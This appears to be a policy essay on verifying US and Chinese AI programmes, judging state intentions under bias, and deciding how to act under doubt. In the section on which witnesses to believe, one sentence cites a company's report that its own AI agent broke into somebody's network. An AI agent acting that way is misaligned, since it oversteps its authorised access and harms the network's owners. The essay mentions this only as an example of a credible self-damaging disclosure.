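Sales and customs records give a second estimate of A's chips, though they miss smuggled ones. To use either estimate, the two sides must first agree which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors or gaming chips could also be used to break an agreement. Harack and colleagues warn that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones.

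*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video inspections of exported chips, in which an auditor directs a walk through the data centre to confirm that the chips are there. It rates the method as relatively well established but relatively invasive. Washington could use it to locate American chips in Asia, but it would give Beijing no information about the chips in Texas and would not cover Chinese-made chips.

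To learn what the chips are doing, B needs records that A cannot alter. Harack and colleagues describe one way to make them. Devices on the data centre's network turn the data passing through into short strings of characters called cryptographic commitments. A gives B the strings and keeps the data. The strings don't reveal the data, but even a small change to it would produce a different string. Later, A loads the original data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings, run B's tests and report only whether A kept the rule. B never sees A's model, and A can't train the model to pass the tests because it never sees the questions.

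This could show that A's declared computing followed an agreed rule, such as a ban on training with weapons data, but not what A plans to do with a permitted model or whether A will leave the agreement next year.

Parts of the system are still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's machines and the outside world. The recordings would give B raw evidence of how A used its chips, but B would need other tools to interpret them.

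Chips could also help verify a state's claims. Some already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried using this to test models. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks existing versions are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on them to keep out the United States or China.

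Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices, which the two sides could build together with older and simpler technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both approaches until researchers have done much more work.

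On-site inspection is less ambitious, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now. Inspectors could count chips, examine cables and look for tampering. But inspections take a lot of labour and aren't continuous, so an inspector who arrives on Tuesday can't tell what A computed on Monday unless the site keeps reliable records.

Insiders and contracts are the best evidence of a state's intentions. Engineers often know what their managers have asked them to build, and a contract to connect a model to a missile system shows how the buyer intends to use it. Baker and colleagues suggest interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is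 about an 87% chance that at least one will. If only ten know, the chance is about 10%. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a huge secret training run than a small team that turns a finished model into a weapon.

Public tender documents can show what an army wants to buy, but not whether it received or used the goods. An army can also stop publishing them once it learns that foreigners are reading them.

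Sacks is therefore right about 2026 but too pessimistic about what could follow. Neither government can reliably confirm what the other computes or check its promises about military decisions. But each can already estimate how many chips the other has, and they could probably make rules on large-scale training verifiable within several years if both wanted to. Sacks contrasted AI with the nuclear stand-off, but in 1964 Washington had no acceptable way to verify a missile freeze either.

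### Whether anyone could see superintelligence coming

A government may worry less about a rival's present models than about whether the rival is close to superintelligence. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China could deter each other from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as they called it, works only if each country can see how far the other has progressed.

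AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rival states cannot reliably monitor each other's progress in AI. Chips and data centres may be poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same equipment. Intelligence agencies might miss a breakthrough because it happens too quickly or because there are too many laboratories to watch. A country that caught its rival spying might also assume that the spies were there to steal its work.

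The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid that used a new kind of model and didn't need a stockpile.

The essay's main example, DeepSeek's R1, partly supports its argument. The model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 chips in less than two months, which barely counts as large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition. But the company had released a preview of its reasoning model in November and published a detailed report on V3 in December, so the officials were surprised partly because they had not paid attention to public information.

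Baker and colleagues reply that the most advanced AI has continued to need industrial amounts of computing, even after R1. They accept that a given capability will need fewer chips over time, so monitoring can't keep it rare for ever. But monitoring can let governments see the newest systems and give them some time to prepare defences before others can build those systems.

Harack and colleagues designed their proposals assuming that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms may improve quickly. They think verification could still work, but only if it covers small sites as well as large ones and the state being checked cooperates. This partly answers the objection about scattered laboratories, but the researchers agree with AI Frontiers that spying alone would not reliably reveal what a rival is computing.

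The objection about speed is harder to answer. States may insist on a delay before anyone examines their records so that they can protect current secrets, and B might not discover a broken promise until A had pulled ahead. Hardware that blocked forbidden training runs would avoid the delay, but A would have to agree to install it.

If the next major advance needs hundreds of thousands of chips, a rival will probably see the preparations, even if it misjudges their purpose. The rival may see nothing unusual if a few thousand are enough.

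### Which witnesses to believe

Most people will never inspect a data centre or read a secret intelligence report, so they have to rely on someone who has. The table ranks six kinds of witness by how much to believe their claims about a state's AI when readers cannot examine the evidence themselves. The ranking is a judgement, and good evidence can move any kind of witness up.

| Rank | Witness | What they can see | What interest they have |
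|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | International inspectors | Sites and records that an agreement opens to them | Keeping their access and their reputation for accuracy |
| 2 | Outside evaluators | How a model behaves in tests | Staying on good terms with the company that gives them access |
| 3 | Uninvolved states | Trade, and data centres on their own territory | Doing business with both sides |
| 4 | Defectors and whistleblowers | Orders and secret work close to them | Asylum, money, revenge or conscience |
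| 5 | Rival intelligence services | Intercepted messages, stolen files and satellite images | Supporting their government's policy and not missing a threat |
| 6 | Companies | Their own models, customers and records | Sales, government contracts and lighter regulation |

Inspectors rank first as a source of evidence because they usually answer to several governments that distrust one another, so one of them is likely to challenge a false report. Inspectors also have the best access, at least in principle. But no international body inspects AI data centres, so anyone judging a state's intentions in 2026 has to start with sources lower on the list.

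Outside evaluators can show what a model is able to do, but even an excellent test is weak evidence of what a state intends. Harack says that developers generally let evaluators put questions to a model and read its answers, but not see its training data or weights. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise the test and give false answers. Testing public products also misses any model that a government keeps secret.

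States outside the race have less reason to accuse either side. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radiation from Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. A secret training run would not send detectable material across a border, but countries that host data centres or sell chipmaking equipment can see some of what their customers are doing. However, they may avoid looking closely at customers who bring them a lot of business.

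Defectors can say what a programme is for, which few other witnesses know directly. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Soviet biological weapons institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and gave a largely accurate account of the secret programme. But an Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented mobile weapons laboratories, which the United States then used in its case for war. Both men gave detailed accounts and wanted asylum, so anyone assessing a defector's account needs confirmation from a source who did not get the story from the defector.

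An intelligence service may see more than anyone else on the list except the companies. It ranks low for the public because it often publishes its conclusions without the evidence, which its own government can ask to see. Its conclusions deserve more weight when they contradict its government's policy. In January 2019, after Trump had left the nuclear deal with Iran, American intelligence chiefs told the Senate that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed to make a bomb, and Trump called them naive.

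Companies know the most about their own systems, but they benefit from many of the claims they make. An American laboratory that warns of Chinese progress may be right, but it may also want a defence contract or fewer rules. A company's statement is more believable when it hurts the company, such as a report that its own AI agent broke into somebody's network.

Several witnesses may also be repeating the same source. If an American official, a newspaper and a laboratory all say that a Chinese data centre is training cyberweapons, the newspaper may have heard it from the official, and the official from the laboratory.

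## Allow for the bias of the governments and publics who judge

Two American officials can study the same satellite photograph of a Chinese data centre, agree on how many chips it could run, and still disagree about what China wants. They may have started from different beliefs because they read different histories or worked with different Chinese counterparts. Or one of them may have stopped revising their view in response to evidence. A government that takes advice from both needs some way to tell which of these explains the disagreement.

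### How a friendly act becomes proof of hostility

John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, deeply distrusted the Soviet Union. In a study published in 1962, the political scientist Ole Holsti collected more than 400 of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and other public statements, and scored how they described the Soviet Union in general (good or bad) and its policy (friendly or hostile), strength and success.

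Dulles's general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed when he thought its policy had become friendlier. It should have improved if he had been learning from Soviet conduct. Instead, he described the Soviet Union in those periods as weaker and less successful, so he could explain its friendlier conduct without thinking better of it.

In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need, and told reporters he would rather have the soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs. He would presumably have seen a larger army as a threat too.

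Holsti's study became the standard example of a bad-faith image, a settled belief that an opponent is hostile, which leads people to explain away the opponent's friendly acts. Dulles may have been right about the 1956 cut. Nikita Khrushchev did want more workers for farms and factories, and he was coming to rely on nuclear missiles. But Dulles would probably have given the same explanation if Soviet leaders had sincerely wanted to reduce tension, so he could not have found out whether they did by interpreting their actions this way.

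In the earlier example of state A's model for finding weaknesses in electricity grid software, a judge in state B thought that 60% of peaceful states and 20% of hostile ones would hand over a list of the weaknesses. If the judge starts with a 20% belief that A is peaceful, receiving the list should raise it to 43%. Suppose the judge receives the list and then makes the mistake of raising the estimate for hostile states to 60%, reasoning that a hostile state would of course do this to make B relax. The judge's belief then stays at 20%. If A opened its laboratory next, the judge could make the same adjustment and again stay at 20%.

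The judge can guard against this by writing down both percentages before A acts. A new fact can justify changing them later, for example if B's engineers discover that A left the worst weaknesses off the list, but the judge should be able to name that fact.

A suspicious judge can also treat missing evidence as a bad sign. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. The group found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that it might already have done so in secret.

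As in the earlier example of the hidden data centre, finding no sign of a weapon should make it seem slightly less likely that one exists, even though states do hide weapons. An analyst makes Team B's mistake if they look for a secret Chinese training run, find none and become more worried about China's skill at hiding.

Governments usually explain their own conduct more generously than a rival's. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders who blame a rival's unwelcome acts on its character, as Mercer described, see their own acts as a response to circumstances. An American official may therefore believe that China's military forced Washington to limit chip sales, but that China is trying to make its own chips in order to dominate. A Chinese official can believe that the American limits forced China to make its own chips, and that Washington imposed them in order to dominate.

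### Leaders and intelligence services look at different evidence

Even without a bad-faith image, people in the same government may reach different conclusions because they notice different things. Keren Yarhi-Milo studied about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn how governments judged an adversary's intentions. Leaders often relied on vivid evidence, such as a personal meeting or a shocking event, and interpreted it through what they already believed. Intelligence services relied mostly on the adversary's weapons, which they had the staff and equipment to count. She called this pattern selective attention and examined it in three cases.

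| Case | What shaped leaders' views | What intelligence services watched most | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Nazi Germany in the 1930s | Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and thought he would keep his word | Germany's growing armed forces | Hitler broke the Munich agreement within six months |
| The Carter administration and the Soviet Union | The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 changed President Jimmy Carter's mind; his adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski had drawn similar conclusions earlier from Soviet actions in Africa | The Soviet military build-up | Soviet records later suggested that its leaders had mostly feared losing a friendly government |
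| The Reagan administration and Mikhail Gorbachev | President Ronald Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over several meetings | Soviet forces, which stayed large | Gorbachev cut his forces and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall |

Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their impressions of a foreign leader. Chamberlain was disastrously wrong and Reagan was largely right, so a favorable personal impression is poor evidence unless something else supports it. Counting weapons was no better a guide to Gorbachev's intentions, because he could change his aims long before anybody dismantled a tank. Analysts who waited for weapons cuts were late to notice the change.

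The cases involve only two adversaries, and Yarhi-Milo had to judge from documents what persuaded each official, though leaders do not always record their real reasons. Her finding still suggests what to watch for in 2026. Trump talks about his relationship with Xi as if it were a guarantee, while an intelligence agency that can count chips and data centres will be tempted to infer China's aims from them. If the two disagree, a careful official should ask each what evidence of China's intentions they would expect to see if they were wrong.

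Gorbachev's early proposals show how long such a disagreement can last. In January 1986 he wrote to Reagan proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, then made the letter public. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, the letter surprised the administration and set off more than a month of internal debate. Reagan's reply in February dealt only with the first part of the plan.

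American officials had good reason to hesitate. Most of the letter committed the Soviet Union to nothing, and a Soviet leader who wanted to embarrass Washington could have written it too. The officials also had little reason to expect what followed. Savranskaya writes in *Bringing Down the Walls* that in 1985 nobody envisioned the Cold War ending with arms control agreements and handshakes.

### The same proposal under another name

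Officals can also misjudge a proposal through reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. The psychologist Lee Ross, who helped identify the bias in the 1980s with Constance Stillinger, treats it as a barrier to settling disputes in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

In their best-known experiment, Stillinger and her colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a programme of deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. They varied only who had supposedly proposed it. Of the pedestrians told that the plan came from Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unspecified policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from Gorbachev.

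These percentages don't reliably represent the views of Americans in general, because passersby are not a representative sample. The comparison between the groups is more informative. Compared with attribution to the analysts, Gorbachev's name lowered approval by 36 points, while Reagan's raised it by only 10.

The pedestrians may have been reasonable. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet forces than they did, so if he wanted the cuts, they could suspect that the Soviet Union would lose less from them. A buyer may likewise learn something when a car dealer accepts an offer too eagerly. But such suspicion ought to shrink as the proposal becomes more detailed and the judge can check it for hidden advantages.

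A study at Stanford University is harder to explain as caution about an enemy. The university was deciding whether to sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. Students rated several plans, including the one the university eventually adopted, more highly while the plans were still hypothetical. The students did not regard Stanford as a foreign threat, so part of the effect may come from disliking whatever the other party has actually offered.

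Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli participants a peace proposal that the Israeli government had written. Those who believed it was Palestinian rated it lower than those who knew it was Israeli. Hawkish participants also thought a proposal was relatively bad for Israel and good for the Palestinians when the researchers attributed it to a dovish Israeli government. American voters could likewise think a promise to China was worse for their country if it came from a president of the other party.

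Real negotiations rarely allow such a clean test. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. Moscow dismissed it as propaganda, yet Gorbachev later accepted it as the basis of the 1987 missile treaty. Snyder (1988), in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, counts that acceptance among Gorbachev's substantial concessions.

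Soviet leaders may have refused Reagan's offer in 1981 partly out of distrust, but the terms alone could explain the refusal. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy missiles it had been deploying since 1976, while the United States would only have given up missiles it planned to deploy two years later. Some people in the West also suspected that Reagan had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse. By 1987 both sides had missiles in place to destroy, which made the offer a different bargain.

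A government can test itself for reactive devaluation. Its officials can remove the names from a proposal, tell half of their analysts that it came from the rival and the other half that it came from an ally, and compare the ratings. Analysts who follow the news would recognise a famous proposal, so this works best with obscure passages and draft terms.

An American who reads the call for "dominance" in Trump's AI plan as a commercial slogan should consider how it would sound in a plan from Beijing. Readers in Beijing can likewise ask how they would judge Xi's call for AI to remain under human control if Trump had made it.

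### Why a costly gesture may persuade only those who trusted already

A costly signal is supposed to distinguish a sincere state from an insincere one. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested whether people with different attitudes draw the same conclusion from such a signal. They ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

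The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs in response to a costly signal. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of looking harder for faults in information that conflicts with one's beliefs. The signals widened the gap between suspicious and trusting people.

An average can hide a group that a gesture failed to persuade. Suppose that half of the American public trusts Iran somewhat and gives its promise a 60% chance of being sincere, while the other half gives it 20%. A costly gesture raises the first group's estimate to 80% and leaves the second group's unchanged. The average rises from 40% to 50%, so Iran's diplomats might conclude that their gesture had worked, even though it hadn't changed the minds of the people they most needed to convince.

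The experiments did not involve intelligence analysts or presidents, and the Iran deal had already divided Americans along party lines, which could make the pattern stronger than it would be for an unfamiliar AI agreement. Still, a foreign government should find out who doubts it and why before choosing a costly gesture. If American sceptics think that China is hiding a site whenever it offers inspections, a larger donation to safety research probably won't reassure them.

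### When doubt is a sound inference

Doubting a rival's promise is not in itself a bias. If someone has good reasons for a low prior, such as the rival's record, Bayes' rule requires strong evidence before they trust the promise.

A judge who starts out thinking there is only a 5% chance that A is peaceful should raise that to about 14% after A hands over the list of weaknesses, 32% after A opens its laboratory, and 59% after a third act that is equally telling and independent of the others. At 14% the judge is still very suspicious, and might sound much like Dulles in a newspaper interview. Unlike Dulles, though, this judge has raised the estimate in response to evidence and would raise it again if more came in.

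Two judges who agree on how likely peaceful and hostile states are to take an action should revise their beliefs in the same direction when a state takes it, whatever their priors. If a trusting judge becomes more confident that the state is peaceful and a sceptic's view does not change, a low prior cannot explain the difference unless the sceptic was already certain. Otherwise, the sceptic must think a hostile state was just as likely as a peaceful one to take the action, and the two can usefully argue about whether that is true.

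Governments can also be wrong about a rival without being biased. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* describes two American programmes that began with mistaken fears. In one case, the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb worried that Nazi Germany was building one, but the German government had decided by June 1942 not to make an all-out effort. The essay accepts that the scientists were right to push ahead then, given the limited intelligence available.

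The "missile gap", a more troubling case, was the belief among many American experts in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, against about 40 American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that officials had sidelined dissenting views, including some from the US Army and Navy.

Both errors were about what a rival had built or was building, but such mistakes can also distort judgements of its intentions. An American who believed the Soviets had a large lead in missiles might have concluded that Moscow wanted so many in order to attack. The essay reports a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake, and that a faked advance could lead other countries to spend heavily on copying something that may not be achievable. If China staged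 an impressive test of an autonomous drone swarm, American officials could overestimate both China's technology and its willingness to use it.

### How each side reads the other's AI

Chinese military researchers reacted strongly when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in March 2016. In his 2025 dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, the political scientist Wenquan Xiao examined more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. He found that the People's Liberation Army published significantly more articles on military AI than he estimates it would have without AlphaGo. His estimate uses the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison from cases that the event should not have affected.

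Wenquan Xiao calls the match China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. He found in the researchers' writings that they treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power in AI. Patell and Guest quote his conclusion that the researchers saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

DeepMind was an odd choice for this. It was based in London, though its owner, Google, was American, and it had built a program to play a board game. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. A Chinese analyst who assumed in 2016 that Google's work would serve the US armed forces would have been wrong about that contract.

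The assumption looks more plausible now that the Defense Department has contracts with Google and three other leading AI companies. Patell and Guest point out that it could matter even if it were false, because rivals who believe that companies and the government are closely linked may fear the government because of what a company can do. When an American laboratory boasts about a new model, some readers in Beijing will probably take it as a statement about American power.

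The number of publications is an imperfect measure of fear. Some Chinese researchers may have written about AlphaGo because AI had become fashionable or because citing a foreign threat helped them win funding, and American researchers have written for both reasons too.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, writes that the distrust leads each side to ask first whether a proposal to cooperate would benefit the other, even when both worry about the same accidents. In her other essay, she adds that talk of a race makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without appearing to give up an advantage. An official might therefore reject a useful agreement on reporting accidents while privately thinking it sensible.

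She also thinks the two countries differ on how trust develops. In her account, Western governments tend to believe that rules and transparency can gradually build it, while Chinese officials more often think the two sides need it before they can cooperate on sensitive technology. If she is right, a Chinese official could take an American demand for inspections as an accusation and refuse, and Americans could then take the refusal as an admission of guilt.

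This is one scholar's generalisation, and China has not always waited for trust. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has accepted international inspections of its declared chemical sites ever since. An official who had some other reason to refuse could also use the cultural difference as an excuse.

On the American side, Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to break any limits on AI, are just as suspicious of its diplomacy. They see Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way for Beijing to write the rules while sounding cooperative, and they even call international frameworks for governing AI an "attack vector".

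Their reading is much like Dulles's. They take China's support for rules on AI as evidence of hostile plans, and they could have taken a refusal to discuss rules the same way. They also dismiss as baseless the hope, expressed in the US government's own 2026 defence strategy, that China could accept a "decent peace". Their essay does not describe anything Beijing could do to change their minds.

Neither essay states government policy, and the officials who make policy may think differently. Some of what looks like hostility may also have a cause other than ill will. Wenquan Xiao argues that governments often impose economic restrictions when their leverage is about to disappear rather than when it is greatest. On his account, the United States limited chip exports because China was getting closer to making its own chips. A Chinese official who read those limits as proof of a new plan to crush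 China would miss part of the explanation, though the limits would hurt Chinese companies either way.

### The case that the suspicion is earned

Dodge and Hochberg would object that the real danger is trusting too much. They recall that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and that the other signatories knew and did nothing to stop it. In their view, American politicians made a similar mistake after the Cold War by assuming that economic reform would make China politically freer. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler also fits their argument.

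Wishful thinking is a bias too, and a president who badly wants an agreement before an election may be more prone to it. A government that corrected only for excessive suspicion could end up judging less accurately than before. Writing down estimates in advance guards against both biases, because it also makes a broken promise harder to explain away.

Dodge and Hochberg give a more specific reason for doubt. China is behind in the most capable models and in advanced chips, they argue, so it would benefit if everyone slowed down. This is plausible, but the same interest could lead China to propose a limit honestly, because a country that wants to catch up would gain from a limit that both sides kept. It would gain even more if it could cheat undetected. China's position in the race therefore explains why it would propose rules, but doesn't show whether it would obey them.

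Chinese officials can make a similar case against Washington. The United States leads in AI and opposes global rules that might hold it back. A country seeking dominance would do this, but so would one that believed its lead kept the world safe. Each country's self-interest is real, but it is weak evidence of hostile plans.

The two countries' records are stronger grounds for suspicion than either argument from self-interest. China's missiles in the South China Sea and the agreements that the United States has left should count even for a judge who has checked carefully for bias. But neither record can justify assuming what the next piece of evidence will show before seeing it.

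### Whom the public trusts with AI

Few citizens will read a verification proposal or an official summary of talks, but their opinions affect what governments can do. In two survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might be doing so. A public that disbelieves a rival's promise may therefore push its own government to develop the weapons that the rival fears.

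The most useful international survey comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. In 2025 it asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, along with a separate sample in the United States, whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table gives the median across countries, so trust was higher in half of the countries and lower in the other half.

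| Who would regulate AI | Median share of adults who trust them to do it effectively |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| The European Union | 53% |
| The United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

The 10-point gap between the United States and China is smaller than the 16-point gap between the European Union and the United States. This should trouble American officials who assume that the rest of the world sees their country as the obvious guardian of safe AI, as well as Chinese officials who present their country as a voice for everyone else.

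The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not. A Republican was president at the time, and 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Some respondents may have been judging Trump rather than American AI policy, and the same could be true of foreigners who were asked about the United States.

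Pew did not survey people in China. Edelman, a public relations company, surveys them for its yearly study of trust, and reported in 2025 that 72% of its Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. We can learn little from this about whom the respondents would trust to control AI. A person in Shanghai may trust AI because a translation app works well, and still think that the Pentagon will use AI to attack China.

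People in China may also be afraid to criticise the government in polls, and a larger sample would not fix that. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure this, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. Half of the participants read a list of harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with one sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, then about 60% must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody knows which individuals do.

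In a 2024 study by Carter and colleagues, more than 90% of Chinese participants said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support was between 50% and 70% in list experiments, which conceal each person's answer. Asking Chinese citizens directly whether they believe Xi's promises about AI would probably overstate their belief too. Their opinion of American promises might be easier to measure, since criticising Washington carries little risk, but some people could exaggerate their distrust to seem patriotic.

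It is safer to ask Americans about their own military. In Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, 49% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public's interest, and 50% had that much confidence in university researchers. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and people's confidence in their own military is a poor guide to what foreigners think of it.

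None of these surveys measured whether people believe a state's declared purpose. Someone may trust China to regulate chatbots strictly but expect its army to use AI without restraint, or think the United States incapable of regulating AI companies but believe that its generals will keep humans in charge of major attacks. None of the surveys included a question about the military promise that Bessent described after Shenzhen or the narrower nuclear pledge of 2024.

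Researchers could measure that belief by adapting the pedestrian experiment. They could show people in the United States, China and several other countries the same pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, randomly attributing it to Washington, Beijing or a country outside the race, such as Brazil. They would then ask how likely that government was to keep the pledge. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two versions would take about 400 people per version. A second part could add an offer of inspections to some versions, to test whether the offer raised belief among people who already distrusted the country.

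The version that attributes the pledge to Brazil would matter most for interpreting the answers. If Americans doubted Brazil's pledge nearly as much as China's, much of their doubt would be about whether any army can keep such a promise, and friendlier relations with Beijing would do little to remove that doubt.

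## Decide how to act while doubt remains

A government that has corrected for its own bias will usually still be unsure what its rival intends. It can act anyway, but it has to know how much doubt to accept, which depends on how the harm from trusting a hostile state compares with the harm from fighting a peaceful one.

Patell and Guest derive a threshold in an appendix to their paper, for the game in which state B can attack state A now or wait and risk being dominated. Suppose war would cost B 20 and domination by A would cost it 100. If B attacks, it loses 20 for certain. If B waits, it loses 100 should A turn out to be hostile, and nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance of hostility, waiting costs B 10 on average, so it should wait. At 30%, waiting costs 30, so it should attack. B should therefore hold back only if

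p ≤ c / V_B

where p is the chance that A will exploit its advantage, c is what a war would cost B, and V_B is what B would lose if A dominated it. With these invented numbers the threshold is 20%.

Earlier, two judges watched A hand over its list of software weaknesses and open its laboratory. The judge who started at even odds now puts the chance that A is hostile at 10% and holds back. The judge who started at 80% now puts it at 31% and attacks, even though both agree on how strong the evidence is. A third act, equally telling and independent of the others, would lower the second judge's estimate to 13%, if A had time to perform it.

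Most broken promises do too little harm for the threshold to matter. If B would lose less from A's cheating than from a war, the ratio is above 100%, and B should not attack even if it is certain that A is lying. Undelivered coal, for example, would harm B much less than a war would.

### When a peaceful state changes

The judge's 10% covers only the chance that A is hostile already. A could also be peaceful now and hostile by the time it can dominate B, which Patell and Guest call type shift. New leaders may take over, or the same leaders may want more when they can get it. No official has ever held power on this scale, so Patell and Guest expect that rivals may assume the worst.

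If B thinks a peaceful A has a 15% chance of changing in this way, the danger rises from the original 10% to about 24%, because B must add 15% of the remaining 90%. B now attacks, even though A has done everything that previously satisfied the judge.

Even perfect proof of A's sincerity might not be enough to make waiting safe for B. Imagine that B knows A's president is peaceful but gives each election an 8% chance of bringing in a hostile successor. If A will become dominant after two elections, the risk of a hostile successor by then is about 15%, and B waits. If it will take three, the risk is about 22%, which is over the threshold. But a longer wait would also give B more time to catch up, so B should attack now only if it expects no later chance to stop A.

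Type shift may undermine some promises less than the appendix implies. Patell and Guest apply it to a promise backed by a penalty, but in their game a large enough penalty deters hostile states too, so it should still deter A if A becomes hostile. Such a promise fails only if A comes to value dominance more than avoiding the penalty. A signal that only reveals A's present character would not deter A if it later became hostile.

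### What the threshold leaves out

The rule assumes that A is certain to gain its advantage without a war, and that a war is certain to prevent it. If A has only an even chance of becoming dominant, the suspicious judge's 31% becomes a 15% chance of domination, and that judge should wait as well. If an attack would stop A's programme only half the time, B would suffer the harm of a war and still face half the danger, so B should attack only if the chance of exploitation is above 40%.

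Small errors in the estimates can reverse the decision. The first judge reached 10% by guessing that one hostile state in five would perform each of A's two acts. If two in five would, the same acts leave a 31% chance that A is hostile, which is well over the threshold. The harm from war is even harder to guess. Setting it at 10 lowers the threshold to 10%, and setting it at 40 raises the threshold to 40%.

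Governments may also overrate their chances in a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could each expect to win the same war. Either might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. A government whose estimate falls anywhere near the threshold should prefer waiting, or another step it can reverse, because it could still attack later but could not undo an attack.

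B's suspicion may also change A's behaviour. If B prepares to strike, a peaceful A may strike first or decide that it can be safe only by dominating B. B's preparations would then raise the chance of hostility in the formula.

A milder version of this happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for the leading laboratories to "pace the frontier". According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), he combined this with tighter export controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. The proposal may have been sincere about safety, but the measures to preserve the democracies' lead gave Beijing a good reason to see a slowdown as a trap. China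 also had other reasons to refuse, since it was narrowing the gap in AI models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States.

### Choices between trust and war

In the game, B has only two choices, but a real government has several others. The table compares five responses by what happens if A was sincere and if A was not.

| What B does | If A was sincere | If A was hostile |
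|---|---|---|
| Hedges, by repairing its networks and protecting its nuclear forces | B has spent some money | B has less to lose, but A may still dominate it |
| Matches A's programme | B has fed an arms race and made accidents more likely | B may stop A from pulling ahead |
| Cooperates on condition that A does too | Both avoid a race | B loses time before it detects the cheating |
| Sabotages A's programme | B has attacked a peaceful state, which may retaliate | B gains time, if the sabotage works |
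| Attacks openly | B has started a needless war, perhaps a nuclear one | B may stop A, at the cost of a war |

Hedging can be the best choice for both judges, even though they disagree about A. Suppose it causes B a loss of 4 and halves the harm from domination, to 50. For the judge who sees a 10% chance that A is hostile, the average loss from hedging is 9 (4 plus 10% of 50), slightly less than the 10 from trust. For the judge at 31%, it is about 19, slightly less than the 20 from war.

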